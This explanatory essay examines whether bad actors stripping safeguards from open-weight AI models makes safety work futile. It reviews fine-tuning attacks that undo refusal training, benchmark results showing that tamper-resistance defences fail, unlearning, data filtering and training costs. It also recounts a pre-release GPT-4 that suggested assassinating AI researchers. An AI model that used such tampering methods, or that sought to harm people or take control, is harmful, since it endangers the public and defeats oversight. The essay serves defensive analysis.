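# Does the removal of safeguards by bad actors make AI safety work futile?

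## What is the argument that removable safeguards make safety work futile?

AI safety work is research and engineering to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm. Much of it produces safeguards, such as training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests, filters on its inputs and outputs, and monitoring of its users. Anyone with a copy of a model can remove many of these safeguards, and developers can leave them out when they train a model from scratch. Some people conclude that careful developers cannot prevent a catastrophe, because somebody careless or malicious will eventually run an equally powerful system without the safeguards. The worry is mainly about future systems, especially those able to take control away from humanity.

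### How a model gets its abilities and its safeguards

The general-purpose AI models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. Numbers called weights record the strengths of these connections, and together they hold what the model has learned. Anyone with a copy of the weights and suitable hardware can run the model and alter it.

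Developers set a model's weights in two main stages, described by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) in the second *International AI Safety Report*, a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts. In the first stage, pretraining, developers feed the model billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Pretraining produces a base model, which has broad knowledge but no settled way of responding to users' requests.

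Post-training supplies that. Developers fine-tune the base model on examples of good answers, then reward it for answers that human raters prefer. This takes a lot of human labour but less computing than pre-training, and the datasets can be tiny. Some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples produced by a stronger model. Post-training now improves a model's abilities as well as its behaviour. Bengio and colleagues note that recent gains in ability have come increasingly from this stage.

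Safeguards are a separate layer of training, as the development of OpenAI's GPT-4 shows. According to *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023), OpenAI first trained the model to be as helpful as possible, then trained it again to be harmless. Between the two stages, a tester posed as a radical determined to slow AI progress. The model suggested assassinating leaders in the field and gave names and reasons.

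Developers add most safeguards at this late stage or outside the model. In post-training, they teach the model to refuse harmful requests, train it to resist known tricks for getting around those refusals, and try to suppress knowledge of, say, biological weapons. Filters and account monitoring are part of the system built around the model. ChatGPT, for example, is a product that combines several models, such as GPT-5, with an interface and content processing. Someone who obtains only the weights doesn't get the filters or monitoring.

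A developer could keep dangerous material out of the pretraining data, which makes a model more resistant to later tampering. But filtering so much data is expensive and error-prone, whether a document is harmful depends on context, and the model may lose useful knowledge too. Filtering also seems to work better on broad fields of knowledge than on narrow behaviours. A model able to seize power would presumably rely on general skills such as planning and programming, and a developer could not filter those out and still have a product to sell.

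Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model. Users can then retrain the model on harmful examples, delete the code that blocks harmful uses and run it where no one is monitoring it, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Theft would have a similar effect on closed models, although Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025.

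### The four premises

The futility argument needs more than removable safeguards. Set out in full, it has four premises:

1. Whoever holds a model can remove its safeguards, and whoever trains one can omit them.
2. Many actors will come to hold takeover-capable models, meaning models that, run at sufficient scale, could gain control over humanity for themselves or for their operators.
3. At least one of those actors will remove or omit the safeguards.
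4. One such system is enough for catastrophe.

From these follows the conclusion that the safety work of careful developers does not change the outcome.

Premise 1 is a claim about technology that researchers can test now, on existing models. The other three are forecasts. Premise 3 rests mostly on arithmetic, not on a dark view of human nature. Suppose each of *n* actors has the same small chance *p* of running a system without safeguards, and that they decide independently. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With *p* at 1 per cent, that chance is about 10 per cent for ten actors, 63 per cent for a hundred, and more than 99 per cent for five hundred. So premise 3 nearly follows from premise 2 if the number of actors is large enough.

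The assumption that developers act independently is probably unrealistic, though, because they hire from the same pool, use the same software, answer to the same regulators and read about each other's accidents. These shared influences could make almost all of them careful or almost all of them careless, and the simple formula would be misleading in either case.

Premise 4 gets less attention than it deserves. If it is false, people could stop an unsafeguarded system using other AI systems, police forces, armies or power switches, and the question becomes how much damage it does first. "Catastrophe" here means that humans lose control or that one operator seizes it. A model too weak to take over could still help someone cause a pandemic that kills a great many people. That danger is more immediate. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025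 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices build biological weapons.

### Three different disasters

People who make the argument often run together three kinds of disaster, which the premises fit unequally well.

The first case is a malicious operator who strips the refusals from an obedient model. This is the plainest example of Premise 1, since the model remains as capable as before and now carries out requests it would have refused. Alignment research, the effort to make AI systems act as their makers intend, can also help him, because the more reliably a model follows instructions, the more useful it is to whoever has removed its limits. But what the operator can achieve still depends on what the model can do, and removing a chatbot's refusals does not make it capable of a takeover.

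A careless developer who builds a system that nobody controls differs from people who want to do harm, because no one wants this outcome, including him. Bengio and colleagues use "loss of control" for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it, and they judged in February 2026 that the systems of the time lacked the capabilities for it. The careless developer omits safeguards because they are expensive, he is in a hurry, or he thinks the danger is imaginary, and all three reasons can change. If careful developers find a cheap method that works, he has a selfish motive to copy it, so premise 3 is much less secure for him than for people who want to do harm.

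An operator could also order a fully intent-aligned system to seize power. An intent-aligned system tries to do what its operator wants, whether or not the operator's aims are good, so nothing has malfunctioned and there may have been no safeguard to remove. The operator could be a government, a company's leadership or a thief, and there would be more such operators in the alignment researcher Seth Herd's proliferation scenario. Guest and colleagues call this the "bad principal problem", where the principal is whoever the system is aligned with. They distinguish it from accidents, which no one intends, and from misuse, in which a user wants something that the developer does not. In their scheme, a person who strips a model's safeguards also belongs under the bad principal problem, because the model is then aligned with that person.

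Successful alignment would therefore nearly solve the problem of the careless developer, provided he adopts it, but it offers no protection against the power-seeking operator and may help him. Against the malicious operator, we would need refusals that he cannot remove. Someone who argues that we will lose control of AI because safeguards are easy to remove has switched from the malicious operator to the careless developer without explaining why one problem leads to the other.

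### Bostrom's vulnerable world

The general form of the argument is older than the current generation of AI. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) imagines that physicists in the 1930s discovered how to set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Secrecy fails because others are bound to make the same discovery, and a ban on the materials fails because they are everywhere. Cities are destroyed by extortionists, nihilists and people who just want to see what would happen.

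Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". That is a condition in which states cannot reliably stop individuals from committing even the most widely condemned acts, no mechanism reliably solves global coordination problems, and people's motives vary as widely as they do now, so that a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. By devastation he means an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a halving of world output that lasts more than a decade, which is a much lower threshold than a permanent loss of human control.

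How many people must have the means depends on how much damage each can do with them. Bostrom compares two projects that would each take five semi-skilled people a year. If they make one bulky bomb of a few kilotons, most cities probably survive, but if they make a germ that kills billions after a single release, civilisation probably ends within a few years. Premises 2 and 4 trade off in the same way, because the more damage one AI system can do, the fewer people must have one for the argument to hold.

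This also explains why reforming the reckless may reduce the risk so little. Bostrom estimates that halving the number of people who would use such a technology to destroy would cut the risk by perhaps 5 or 10 per cent. Nobody knows in advance how many such people it would take to cause devastation; it could be thousands, or one. Suppose the number required is equally likely to fall in any of several powers of ten. Halving the number of destructive people lowers it by about 0.3 of a power of ten, which averts disaster only if the original group was large enough to cause it and the remaining half is not. That happens in about 10 per cent of cases if the range spans three powers of ten, and 5 per cent if it spans six.

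He allows one exception, for technology that is new and needs special equipment. The people able to use it may be a small group that others can identify and screen, and a few years of screening could leave time for more lasting protection. Takeover-capable models may well fit this description at first.

Bostrom's example of easy nuclear weapons resembles the malicious operator, and he has other parallels for the careless developer. In 1954 American scientists expected a yield of 6 megatons from a bomb test called Castle Bravo and got 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one isotope of lithium would not contribute. If the earlier calculation that a nuclear blast would not ignite the atmosphere had contained a similar error, no one would have been left to correct it. Bostrom then supposes that the makers of the first atomic bomb had known of a 1 per cent chance of ignition, and that ten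 more years of study could have settled the question. They might have gone ahead anyway for fear that Germany would get the bomb first. An AI developer could likewise cause a disaster through ignorance, or accept a known risk because of a rival, and better knowledge would solve only the first problem.

Bostrom argues that caution by a single actor does almost nothing when destruction is easy and many people have the means. It can help when the danger is a hidden accident, but only if many incautious actors don't reach the same technology before the world has found some other protection.

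He treats the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false, and he does not conclude that civilisation is doomed. He looks for a remedy mainly in far stronger policing and global governance. One example is having everyone wear a camera and microphone around their neck, which at US$140 a person each year would cost less than 1 per cent of world output. He concedes that such surveillance could protect despots from rebellion or be used to impose one ideology on everyone, and that a world government could fail everywhere at once if the wrong people captured it. He leaves open whether the protection would be worth those dangers.

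The physicist and writer Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, contrasts that hypothesis with a "Friendly World Hypothesis", the view that it is extremely unlikely that any attainable set of capabilities would make the end of civilisation nearly inevitable, even under the present semi-anarchic arrangements. He treats the two as ends of a continuum and points out that physics alone does not determine where the world lies between them. For example, whether a given molecule can start a pandemic depends partly on the immune systems it encounters. Similarly, for premise 4, whether one AI system is enough depends on what opposes it.

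### The careful builder and the sloppy one

*The second system problem*, by the pseudonymous blogger dynomight, applies Bostrom's thought experiment directly to AI safety. It challenges a familiar argument: superhuman AI is dangerous by default, careful people can work out how to make it safe, so they should do that at once and everyone will be safe. Dynomight grants the first two steps and imagines that a smart, careful builder solves the problem and switches on an AI that would never hurt anyone. A second builder admires it and makes his own, but he is sloppy, so his AI is unsafe and everyone dies.

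The second builder in the story fails to include a safeguard, and his failure requires neither malice nor the removal of one. Stopping him would take regulation, secrecy, control of hardware or mass surveillance, which dynomight considers largely separate from the technical problem of alignment and perhaps harder.

Society could try to make itself robust instead, but an adversary much cleverer than its victims would look for a way around any defense. Dispersing the population might work against bombs, though it would mean giving up cities. Dynomight calculates that if Americans lived spread out evenly, the largest warhead in the US stockpile would put about 1,200 people inside its radius of heavy damage. Manhattan is around 670 times denser than that. But if humanity were divided into sealed cells of five million people to contain a virus, the AI could design one that birds carry.

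That leaves a guardian, an AI safe enough to trust and strong enough to stop the dangerous ones. Dynomight argues that this conflicts with many proposals for making AI safe, because they work by restricting the system. A guardian that only answers questions, only follows orders, or has little access to the world would lose to a rival without those limits. Even an unconfined guardian would lose if the method that made it safe also made it slower or less intelligent, a penalty that researchers call the alignment tax. Dynomight sees three ways out. The guardian could forbid anyone else to build an AI, by whatever means necessary. It could have such a lead that no one ever catches up. Or making an AI safe might turn out not to make it less effective.

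The story is persuasive partly because it ignores resources. The sloppy builder sees the first AI and makes another, as if chips, data, staff and money were as easy to get as glass and batteries. The contests between guardian and rival also match two systems that differ only in their restrictions. The result could be different if the restricted system had a thousand times the hardware, as dynomight concedes in the second way out.

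### Not enough, or no use at all

Dynomight concludes that working out how to build a safe AI "is not enough". This is the weak conclusion, and it is hard to dispute, because no method of making one's own system safe guarantees that a stranger's will be safe. Guest and colleagues accept something similar, so although they call alignment efforts "extremely valuable", they also want governments to keep large computing clusters away from malicious actors and to limit the open release of the most powerful models.

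The strong conclusion that safety work changes nothing requires the four premises and a further assumption that the work leaves those premises unchanged. Yet safety research might produce safeguards that survive tampering (premise 1), make safe methods cheap enough for careless developers to adopt (premise 3), or provide trustworthy systems for defence (premise 4). Delaying a dangerous technology can also matter. Bostrom argues that even if every dangerous technology is bound to arrive, the order of arrival matters, since a protective technology that comes first may reduce the harm from a destructive one. Safety work is futile only if all these effects are negligible. Nielsen (2025) makes a different objection, that much alignment work speeds progress towards catastrophic capabilities, which would make it worse than useless.

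The strong conclusion also leaves out the risk from the careful developer's own system. If three developers each run a 20 per cent risk of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one does is 49 per cent. If one of them eliminates its own risk, that chance drops to 36 per cent. With a hundred actors at 1 per cent each, eliminating one actor's risk lowers the total only from 63.4 per cent to 63.0. The numbers are invented, but they show that one developer's care can matter a great deal when there are few developers, so the case for futility depends heavily on premise 2.

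## How easily are safeguards removed, and can they be made to last?

Researchers can test part of premise 1 directly by trying to remove the safeguards from open-weight models. Trained refusals, the most familiar safeguard, failed in all 21 models in one recent comparison. Keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model from the start works much better, but it suits only some dangers.

### Why late safeguards are shallow

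Safety training mostly changes whether a model uses an ability and leaves the ability in place. A model that refuses to discuss a dangerous virus may still retain what it learned about the virus in pretraining.

Safeguards are easy to remove partly because of how training works. For each batch of examples, a program calculates how a small change to each weight would affect the model's answers. The result, called the gradient, shows which way to move the weights to make the wanted answers more likely, and the program moves them slightly in that direction. This is one training step, and safety training repeats it until the model reliably refuses harmful requests. A small adjustment that stops the model from revealing harmful knowledge achieves this as well as erasing the knowledge would. Someone who has the weights can then train the model the other way, and only has to undo that small adjustment.

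*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes research from 2023 that called this adjustment a "wrapper" around the model's underlying capabilities and found that a little further fine-tuning could revive the capabilities it hid. That description fits safety training better than post-training as a whole, which now also adds abilities.

A shallow safeguard can also be removed by accident. A company that fine-tunes an open-weight model on its own harmless documents may weaken the model's refusals without noticing. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) found in *TamperBench* that harmless fine-tuning made models more willing to answer harmful requests while reducing their abilities very little. So premise 1 doesn't depend on malice, and some people who run models without safeguards will not know it.

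### What removal costs

In 2023, researchers undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, a Meta model with 70 billion weights, for under $200 of computing. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, cite this among several similar results and argue that a safety test of a released model is therefore weak evidence about the safety of versions that others make from it. The $200 excludes the researchers' time and skill, but even a total a hundred times higher would be tiny compared with the hundreds of millions of dollars that a leading model costs to develop.

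Most people who want a model without safeguards can download one that someone else has modified. According to Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, developers can already find thousands of versions of advanced models with their safeguards deliberately removed on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models.

Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint work of the AI safety group Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, also warn that one altered copy can reach many users. But fine-tuning the largest open-weight models, or even running them, takes substantial computing and expertise, so at the frontier they expect the risk to come mainly from well-resourced actors. Only one actor has to alter a model, whereas everyone who runs the altered copy needs the hardware. The difficulty of fine-tuning will therefore do little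 to limit the spread of stripped models, but the hardware needed to run them might do more.

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, major developers have begun to use techniques meant to resist tampering, but retraining can still disable safeguards, and researchers cannot yet reliably measure how well these techniques would withstand real attackers.

People who can reach a model only through its developer's website or programming interface are in a weaker position. They can trick the model into giving harmful answers, and often do. The *2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, cites a competition that found over 60,000 successful attacks on 19 commercial systems, but it also reports that developers have greatly increased the effort such attacks take. A developer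 who discovers a trick can block it for every user at once and close the accounts of people who use it. The developer can do neither with a copy on somebody else's computer. Premise 1 is therefore strongest for those who hold the weights, through open release or theft.

### What the refusals were holding back

The danger of removing a safeguard depends on what the model was already able to do. FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, uses the term "safety gap" for the difference in dangerous ability between a model with its safeguards and the same model without them.

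As *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap*, FAR.AI's own account of the project, explains, the researchers estimate a model's effective dangerous ability by multiplying two numbers. One is its accuracy on a test of knowledge related to biological weapons, and the other is the share of dangerous requests it agrees to answer. Suppose a small model gets 40 per cent of the test questions right and a large one gets 80 per cent, and each complies with a tenth of dangerous requests. Their scores are 4 and 8 per cent. If someone strips both so that they comply with 95 per cent of requests, the scores rise to 38 and 76. The gap is 34 points for the small model and 68 for the large one, even though the refusals were equally good. (The figures are invented.)

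Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, found this pattern in real models. They removed the safeguards from Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models ranging from 0.5 billion to 405 billion weights, and the gap widened as the models grew. Removing refusals therefore matters more as models improve.

The knowledge test is only a rough measure of danger, because making a weapon takes much more than answering questions about biology. On a multiple-choice test with four options, random guessing gets about a quarter of the answers right.

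### Training that anticipates tampering

If ordinary refusals are easy to remove, a developer can try to train more durable ones. One method is to simulate the attack in advance. A program fine-tunes the model towards harmful behaviour, as an attacker would, then uses the result to adjust the model so that the same attack would achieve less. It repeats this many times and also trains the model on ordinary tasks so that it stays useful. TAR, one of the best-known defences, works roughly like this.

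Circuit breaking targets a model's activations, the lists of numbers that each layer passes to the next as the model processes text. The developer trains the model to keep its usual activations for harmless text and to produce activations unrelated to the usual ones for harmful text, so that it can no longer process the subject coherently. Some developers add latent adversarial training, in which a program disturbs the activations in ways that provoke bad behaviour and trains the model to behave well despite the disturbance.

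Researchers usually measure a safeguard's resistance by the number of fine-tuning steps a model can take before the unwanted behaviour returns. The count means little without details of the test, since a step may use few or many examples, and an attacker can choose other settings and data. The count also depends on who runs the attack. Hossain and colleagues cite a review led by the AI safety researcher Stephen Casper, which found that researchers who develop defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps. When other researchers tried to break the defences, the best ones lasted only several hundred steps.

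Hossain and colleagues built TamperBench to put models and defences through the same tests. They ran nine kinds of tampering attack on 21 open-weight models, five of which had extra defences, and tried 40 settings for each combination of attack and model. An automated grader scored the models' answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1 for how compliant, specific and convincing they were. For each combination, the team reported the most harmful result in which the model's score on a general knowledge test had fallen by no more than a tenth.

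That last condition matters because clumsy tampering can destroy much of a model's knowledge, and a model that has little knowledge left is not much of a threat, even if it complies with every request. When the team pushed Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, to be as harmful as possible without any limit, its knowledge score fell from 59 per cent to 18.

Even with the condition in place, at least one attack took every model above 0.74. Undefended models of 7 to 8 billion weights reached between 0.86 and 0.90. Most of the models were small by current standards, but preliminary tests on two larger ones found no sign that size protects a model. The 32-billion-weight model reached 0.88 and the 70-billion-weight model reached 0.93.

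The defences did little to change this. Of the five defended models, the one with TAR held up best, lowering the worst score by 0.12. But even before any tampering, it got only about 18 per cent on the knowledge test, compared with 45 per cent for the undefended version. Most of that drop came from wrong answers, though some came from answers in the wrong format. Few developers would accept a drop that large, and their customers could choose another model.

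The team also applied seven defences to three models. Four left average harmfulness under malicious attack within 0.04 of the undefended level on the two models for which the team reports this comparison. Another two cut the Llama models' knowledge scores to below 10 per cent, but their harmfulness still largely returned after an attack.

Defences did better against a weak attacker. In one experiment, the attacker had at most 64 training steps and only 2 per cent of the training data was harmful. With a defence called Booster, tuned for this situation, Qwen3-8B had a harmfulness score of 0.07 after the attack, compared with 0.56 without the defence. The gains on other models were smaller, and under a full-strength attack every defended model in the experiment scored at least 0.82. Such defences might therefore help a developer who hasn't noticed a little harmful material in his fine-tuning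 data, but they would not stop a malicious operator who keeps trying.

### Unlearning

A developer can also try to remove dangerous knowledge after the model has learned it, which researchers call machine unlearning. The method needs two collections of text, one on the subject the model should forget and another on everything it should keep. Training then minimises a sum of the form

*suppression loss + λ × retention loss*

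The first term is high when the model still gives good answers on the forbidden subject, and the second is high when its ordinary performance declines. The number λ sets how much weight the developer gives to ordinary performance.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing*, explain why this gives so little protection against later training. Let *S* be the model's score on the forbidden subject, and suppose an attacker takes one fine-tuning step of size η. Under some simplifying assumptions, the rise in *S* is at most

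η × *L* × ‖*g*‖

plus terms that become negligible when the step is small. Here *g* is the part of the attacker's gradient that affects the forbidden subject, ‖*g*‖ is its size, and *L* limits how sharply the score can respond to changes in the weights. Unlearning lowers *S*, but nothing in its formula makes *g* small. Two models can therefore look equally ignorant on the day of release, and one of them may learn the subject far more quickly than the other.

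Li and colleagues tested this on a model with 2 billion weights, using facts about invented authors that it had never seen. They used four existing unlearning methods to make the model resist learning about those authors, then fine-tuned it on further facts about them. The fine-tuning raised one measure of how readily the model reproduced the facts from 0.112 to 0.326 for one method, and from 0.032 to 0.257 for another. The model had no hidden knowledge to recover, so the result shows that suppression also fails to prevent new learning.

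Their own method, gradient sealing, is meant to make *g* small. The developer first fine-tunes a disposable copy of the model on the forbidden subject to find which internal units change most. The developer then trains the real model so that, on that subject, those units receive inputs in a range where their output is almost flat. Small changes to the weights there barely affect the output, so the gradient nearly disappears and an attacker's training makes little progress.

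In a preliminary experiment, the researchers blocked learning through the most responsive 10 per cent of units in each layer, which reduced the attacker's gain by about 24 per cent. Those units therefore matter, but most of the gain remained. In their tests on several families of models, the complete method resisted later training better than earlier unlearning methods did. Given how earlier defences fared, it would be unwise to rely on the method until other people have tried to break it.

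Relying on the same review by Casper's group, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues report that leading methods of tamper-resistant unlearning withstand only several hundred steps of adversarial fine-tuning in tests by outside researchers. Unlearning therefore only briefly delays someone who has the weights and wants to restore the knowledge. Bengio and colleagues still consider it useful because it can make a model safer for ordinary users, though it also prevents some legitimate uses.

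### Keeping knowledge out from the start

Filtering the pretraining data means that an attacker must collect suitable material and teach the model the subject, rather than unlock knowledge it already has.

O'Brien and colleagues, who work mainly at the research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, tested this by training models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on filtered data and some on unfiltered data. They wanted to keep the filtered models from learning any biology that could help with a biological attack. A simple program first checked each pretraining document against a list of suspicious terms and flagged about 8 per cent. In the full version of the filter, a small language model then classified the flagged documents so that harmless biology could stay in. This second check used less than 1 per cent of the computing needed to train the main model. The strictest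 version skipped it and discarded every flagged document.

The researchers measured the models' knowledge with a public multiple-choice test on subjects related to biological threats, whose questions are harmless in themselves. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46 per cent on the original test, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing, so they removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also tried a version in which the model never saw the options side by side, and the filtered models did no better than chance on it. The filtered models' general knowledge and common sense showed no clear decline.

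The researchers then fine-tuned the models on text about the forbidden subject, for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models that relied on defences added after pretraining. Harmless fine-tuning made no difference to the filtered models, but it quickly undid circuit breaking.

A tenfold improvement over a weak defence is still modest. Each of these attacks took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, which would cost roughly $100 at a rental price of $3 an hour per chip. At the same pace, 500 training steps, which can be enough to defeat unlearning, would take about 50 minutes. The experiment shows that filtering survives some cheap attacks, but not what a group with a hundred times the budget and better training texts could teach the model. Larger models might also learn the missing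 subject faster.

An easier way round the filter is to give the model the missing information in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions based on the summaries of biology papers, giving each model the relevant summary. The filtered models did well on this open-book test. Adding circuit breaking made them much worse at it, which suggests that the two defences complement each other, but no model withstood fine-tuning and open-book help together. O'Brien and colleagues point out that if a search engine can find the dangerous information, a person could find it too, so the model adds little. That is reassuring about isolated facts, but less so if the hard part is understanding and combining many papers, which more capable models can help with.

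They also trained models on false information about the subject. This did not convincingly improve on filtering alone, and it often raised the models' scores on the test. The researchers suspect that text resembling biology, even when it was wrong, taught the models to exploit clues in the questions.

Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues call data curation, which includes filtering, a state-of-the-art way to make open-weight models resist harmful changes, but say that nobody yet understands which kinds of ability it works for. Finding out is slow because, although running a filter may take little compute, researchers have to pretrain a model to learn how filtering affects it.

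### Testing a model at its worst

Developers can also assume that safeguards will fail and test what a model could do without them. OpenAI did this before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025. It fine-tuned them as an attacker might and, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, found that the altered versions did not reach its thresholds for high capability.

Such tests are rare. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), a review by Casper's group, identifies gpt-oss as the only known frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning tests before release. Researchers also disagree on how hard the tester must try. A real attacker may have more patience or data than the tester, or may use methods invented after the release, and the developer cannot take the model back once it is released.

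Worst-case testing is a better response to premise 1 than most tamper-resistance research because it remains useful even if every safeguard is removed. If a model cannot do much harm without its safeguards, it is acceptable whether or not its refusals last. But this only works for models below some level of ability. A model capable of takeover would fail the test by definition, and the developer would learn not to release the weights but would be no closer to making them safe to release.

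### Where tamper resistance runs out

Almost all of this evidence concerns misuse, in which someone asks for dangerous help and the model gives it. Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their framework because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse than closed release does. The tampering tests measure how models answer harmful requests, not whether they try to gain power for themselves. If developers used the same shallow methods to train a model not to seek power, fine-tuning might undo that training too, but experiments on refusals can't show whether it would.

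More basically, filtering suits specialised knowledge better than general skills. Knowledge of dangerous viruses is concentrated in documents that a keyword list can largely identify. A takeover would require planning and programming, which customers also pay for. Planning has no such obvious source to discard, because novels, repair manuals, business emails and mathematical proofs all show people working towards a goal. Models with strong general skills are also best able to look up whatever a filter has removed.

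Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues describe the hardest AI systems to control as those that combine autonomy, generality and high intelligence, and suggest limiting at least one of these when a task doesn't need all three. Someone who has the model's weights can remove some of these limits more easily than others. They can ignore a rule that confines the model to an isolated computer, and they can probably reverse unlearning. They can't easily add intelligence that the model never had, so building a weaker model is the most durable safeguard, but it is also the one that developers competing at the frontier have the least reason to choose.

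Tamper resistance could still help prevent narrower disasters. If filtering stops most amateurs from getting help with a biological weapon, it may save a great many lives, even though it does nothing to prevent a takeover. People who would misuse a model differ in skill and persistence, so a safeguard that takes a few weeks and some expertise to remove will stop some of them.

None of these techniques constrains an actor who trains a model from scratch, because he chooses the data and decides whether to include safeguards. The second half of premise 1, that whoever trains a model can omit safeguards, therefore needs no experimental support. The cost of pretraining does limit who can do this.

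## What would an actor need to obtain a takeover-capable model?

The main objection to the futility argument is to premise 2, that many actors will come to hold takeover-capable models. Removing safeguards is cheap, but it makes a model more willing to do harm without making it more able. Getting that ability is expensive. If only a handful of organisations can obtain such a model and run enough copies of it, premise 3 is weaker too, because the arithmetic behind it assumes many actors.

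### The resource argument

A system trying to take control from humanity would have to carry out long plans, break into well-defended computers, deceive people, and adapt to its opponents' responses. Developers have no cheap way to produce such general abilities. They pretrain models on a vast scale, and although more of the recent improvement comes from post-training, Bengio and colleagues report that using more computing power in pretraining still improves models. Post-training at the frontier is also expensive. Much of it is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts each task many times and a program rewards the successful attempts, so the developer also pays for the computing power used in failed attempts.

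The actor then has to run the model, and one copy on one server is probably not enough for a takeover. Running thousands of copies takes chips, electricity and staff to keep the machines working throughout the attempt. A terrorist cell has nothing comparable to the staff of the leading AI companies. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks AI development, estimated in October 2025 that these companies together had on the order of 10,000 employees.

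The actor has to do all this before anyone notices and cuts the power. Epoch AI uses satellite images and permits to track large AI data centres, including their location and power capacity, and an intelligence agency can presumably track them better.

If this is right, AI falls under the exception Bostrom allows for new technology that needs special equipment. People who would destroy civilisation for its own sake rarely run large organisations, whose leaders usually have a lot to lose.

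How much of this survives depends on the size of the costs and on who has to pay them.

### What a frontier training run costs

Developers measure training in operations, meaning single additions or multiplications. The largest training run known to Epoch AI is that of Grok 4, which the company xAI released in July 2025, at about 5 × 10^26 operations. Three assumptions turn this into a price:

- Each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, which is about 40 per cent of the theoretical maximum of Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip.
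- The developer has 100,000 such chips.
- A chip costs $2 an hour to rent, including power and cooling.

The run then takes

5 × 10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14 × 3,600) ≈ 350 million chip-hours

or about 145 days on 100,000 chips, and costs about $700 million. That is 3.5 million times the $200 that researchers spent on undoing the safety training of Llama 2-Chat. The two models are years apart, but no reasonable adjustment would close a gap of that size.

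The $700 million could easily be too low. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) makes the same kind of calculation for two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. It assumes that chips run at 15 to 35 per cent of their maximum speed in pretraining and cost $1.50 to $3 an hour. On those assumptions, the run above would cost between $600 million and $2.8 billion. Reinforcement learning uses chips even less efficiently than pretraining does.

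The final run is also a small part of what developers spend on research. Denain and Wu estimate that it took about 10 per cent of the $5 billion that OpenAI spent on computing for research and development in 2024. The rest went on things like trial runs, artificial training data and models that OpenAI never released. The share was 12 per cent at Z.ai and 23 per cent at MiniMax. If a $700 million run took 10 per cent of a developer's spending on research computing, that spending would total $7 billion, before salaries.

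A latecomer may avoid much of that. If it learns which methods a leading company found to work after years of failed experiments, it can go almost straight to the final run. Denain and Wu suggest this could explain MiniMax's higher share, but Z.ai was also behind the frontier and its share was close to OpenAI's, so they draw no firm conclusion from three companies. Even with perfect information, a latecomer would still have to pay for the final run.

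Grok 4 is no longer a good guide to the frontier. Leading developers have since released several generations of models, mostly without disclosing how much computing they used, and Grok 4 is still the largest model for which Epoch AI has published an estimate. Epoch AI estimates that the computing used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that growth continued, a leading training run in mid-2026 would have taken about 2.5 × 10^27 operations and cost $3.5 billion at the same prices.

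Such a run would take two years on 100,000 chips. The largest data centre known to Epoch AI, which Amazon owns and Anthropic uses, has the computing power of about 700,000 H100s and could finish the run in three and a half months. It cost about $35 billion and has a capacity of 1.1 gigawatts. An actor who preferred to own 100,000 chips, perhaps to avoid a cloud provider's questions, would need about $5 billion and 160 megawatts at the same cost and power per chip.

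A poorer actor could use fewer chips and train for longer, but with 10,000 chips, the Grok 4 run would take about four years. Chips and training methods would improve in the meantime, so a rival who started later could finish sooner with a better model. Epoch AI uses this kind of reasoning to estimate the longest training run worth attempting.

These costs rule out nearly everyone, but some actors besides the companies now at the frontier could afford them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025, OpenAI used the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's AI laboratory 1 million and SpaceXAI, the successor to xAI, 0.6 million. These five probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI, which puts OpenAI's share at 10 to 15 per cent. That implies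 a world total of roughly 12 to 17 million H100-equivalents, so 100,000 chips would be less than 1 per cent of the supply. A rich government could buy that many, and so could dozens of large companies if they thought it worthwhile. Buying them discreetly would be harder, because Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle hold about 71 per cent of the total.

Nobody knows how much computing power a takeover-capable model would require. If the best current models can't take over, then current spending with current methods isn't enough, and the first model capable of it may cost much more. Better methods lower that cost, and the price of any given level of ability falls over time.

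### Four routes to a model

Only an actor who trains a model from scratch has to pay all these costs, because the other routes rely on somebody else's spending.

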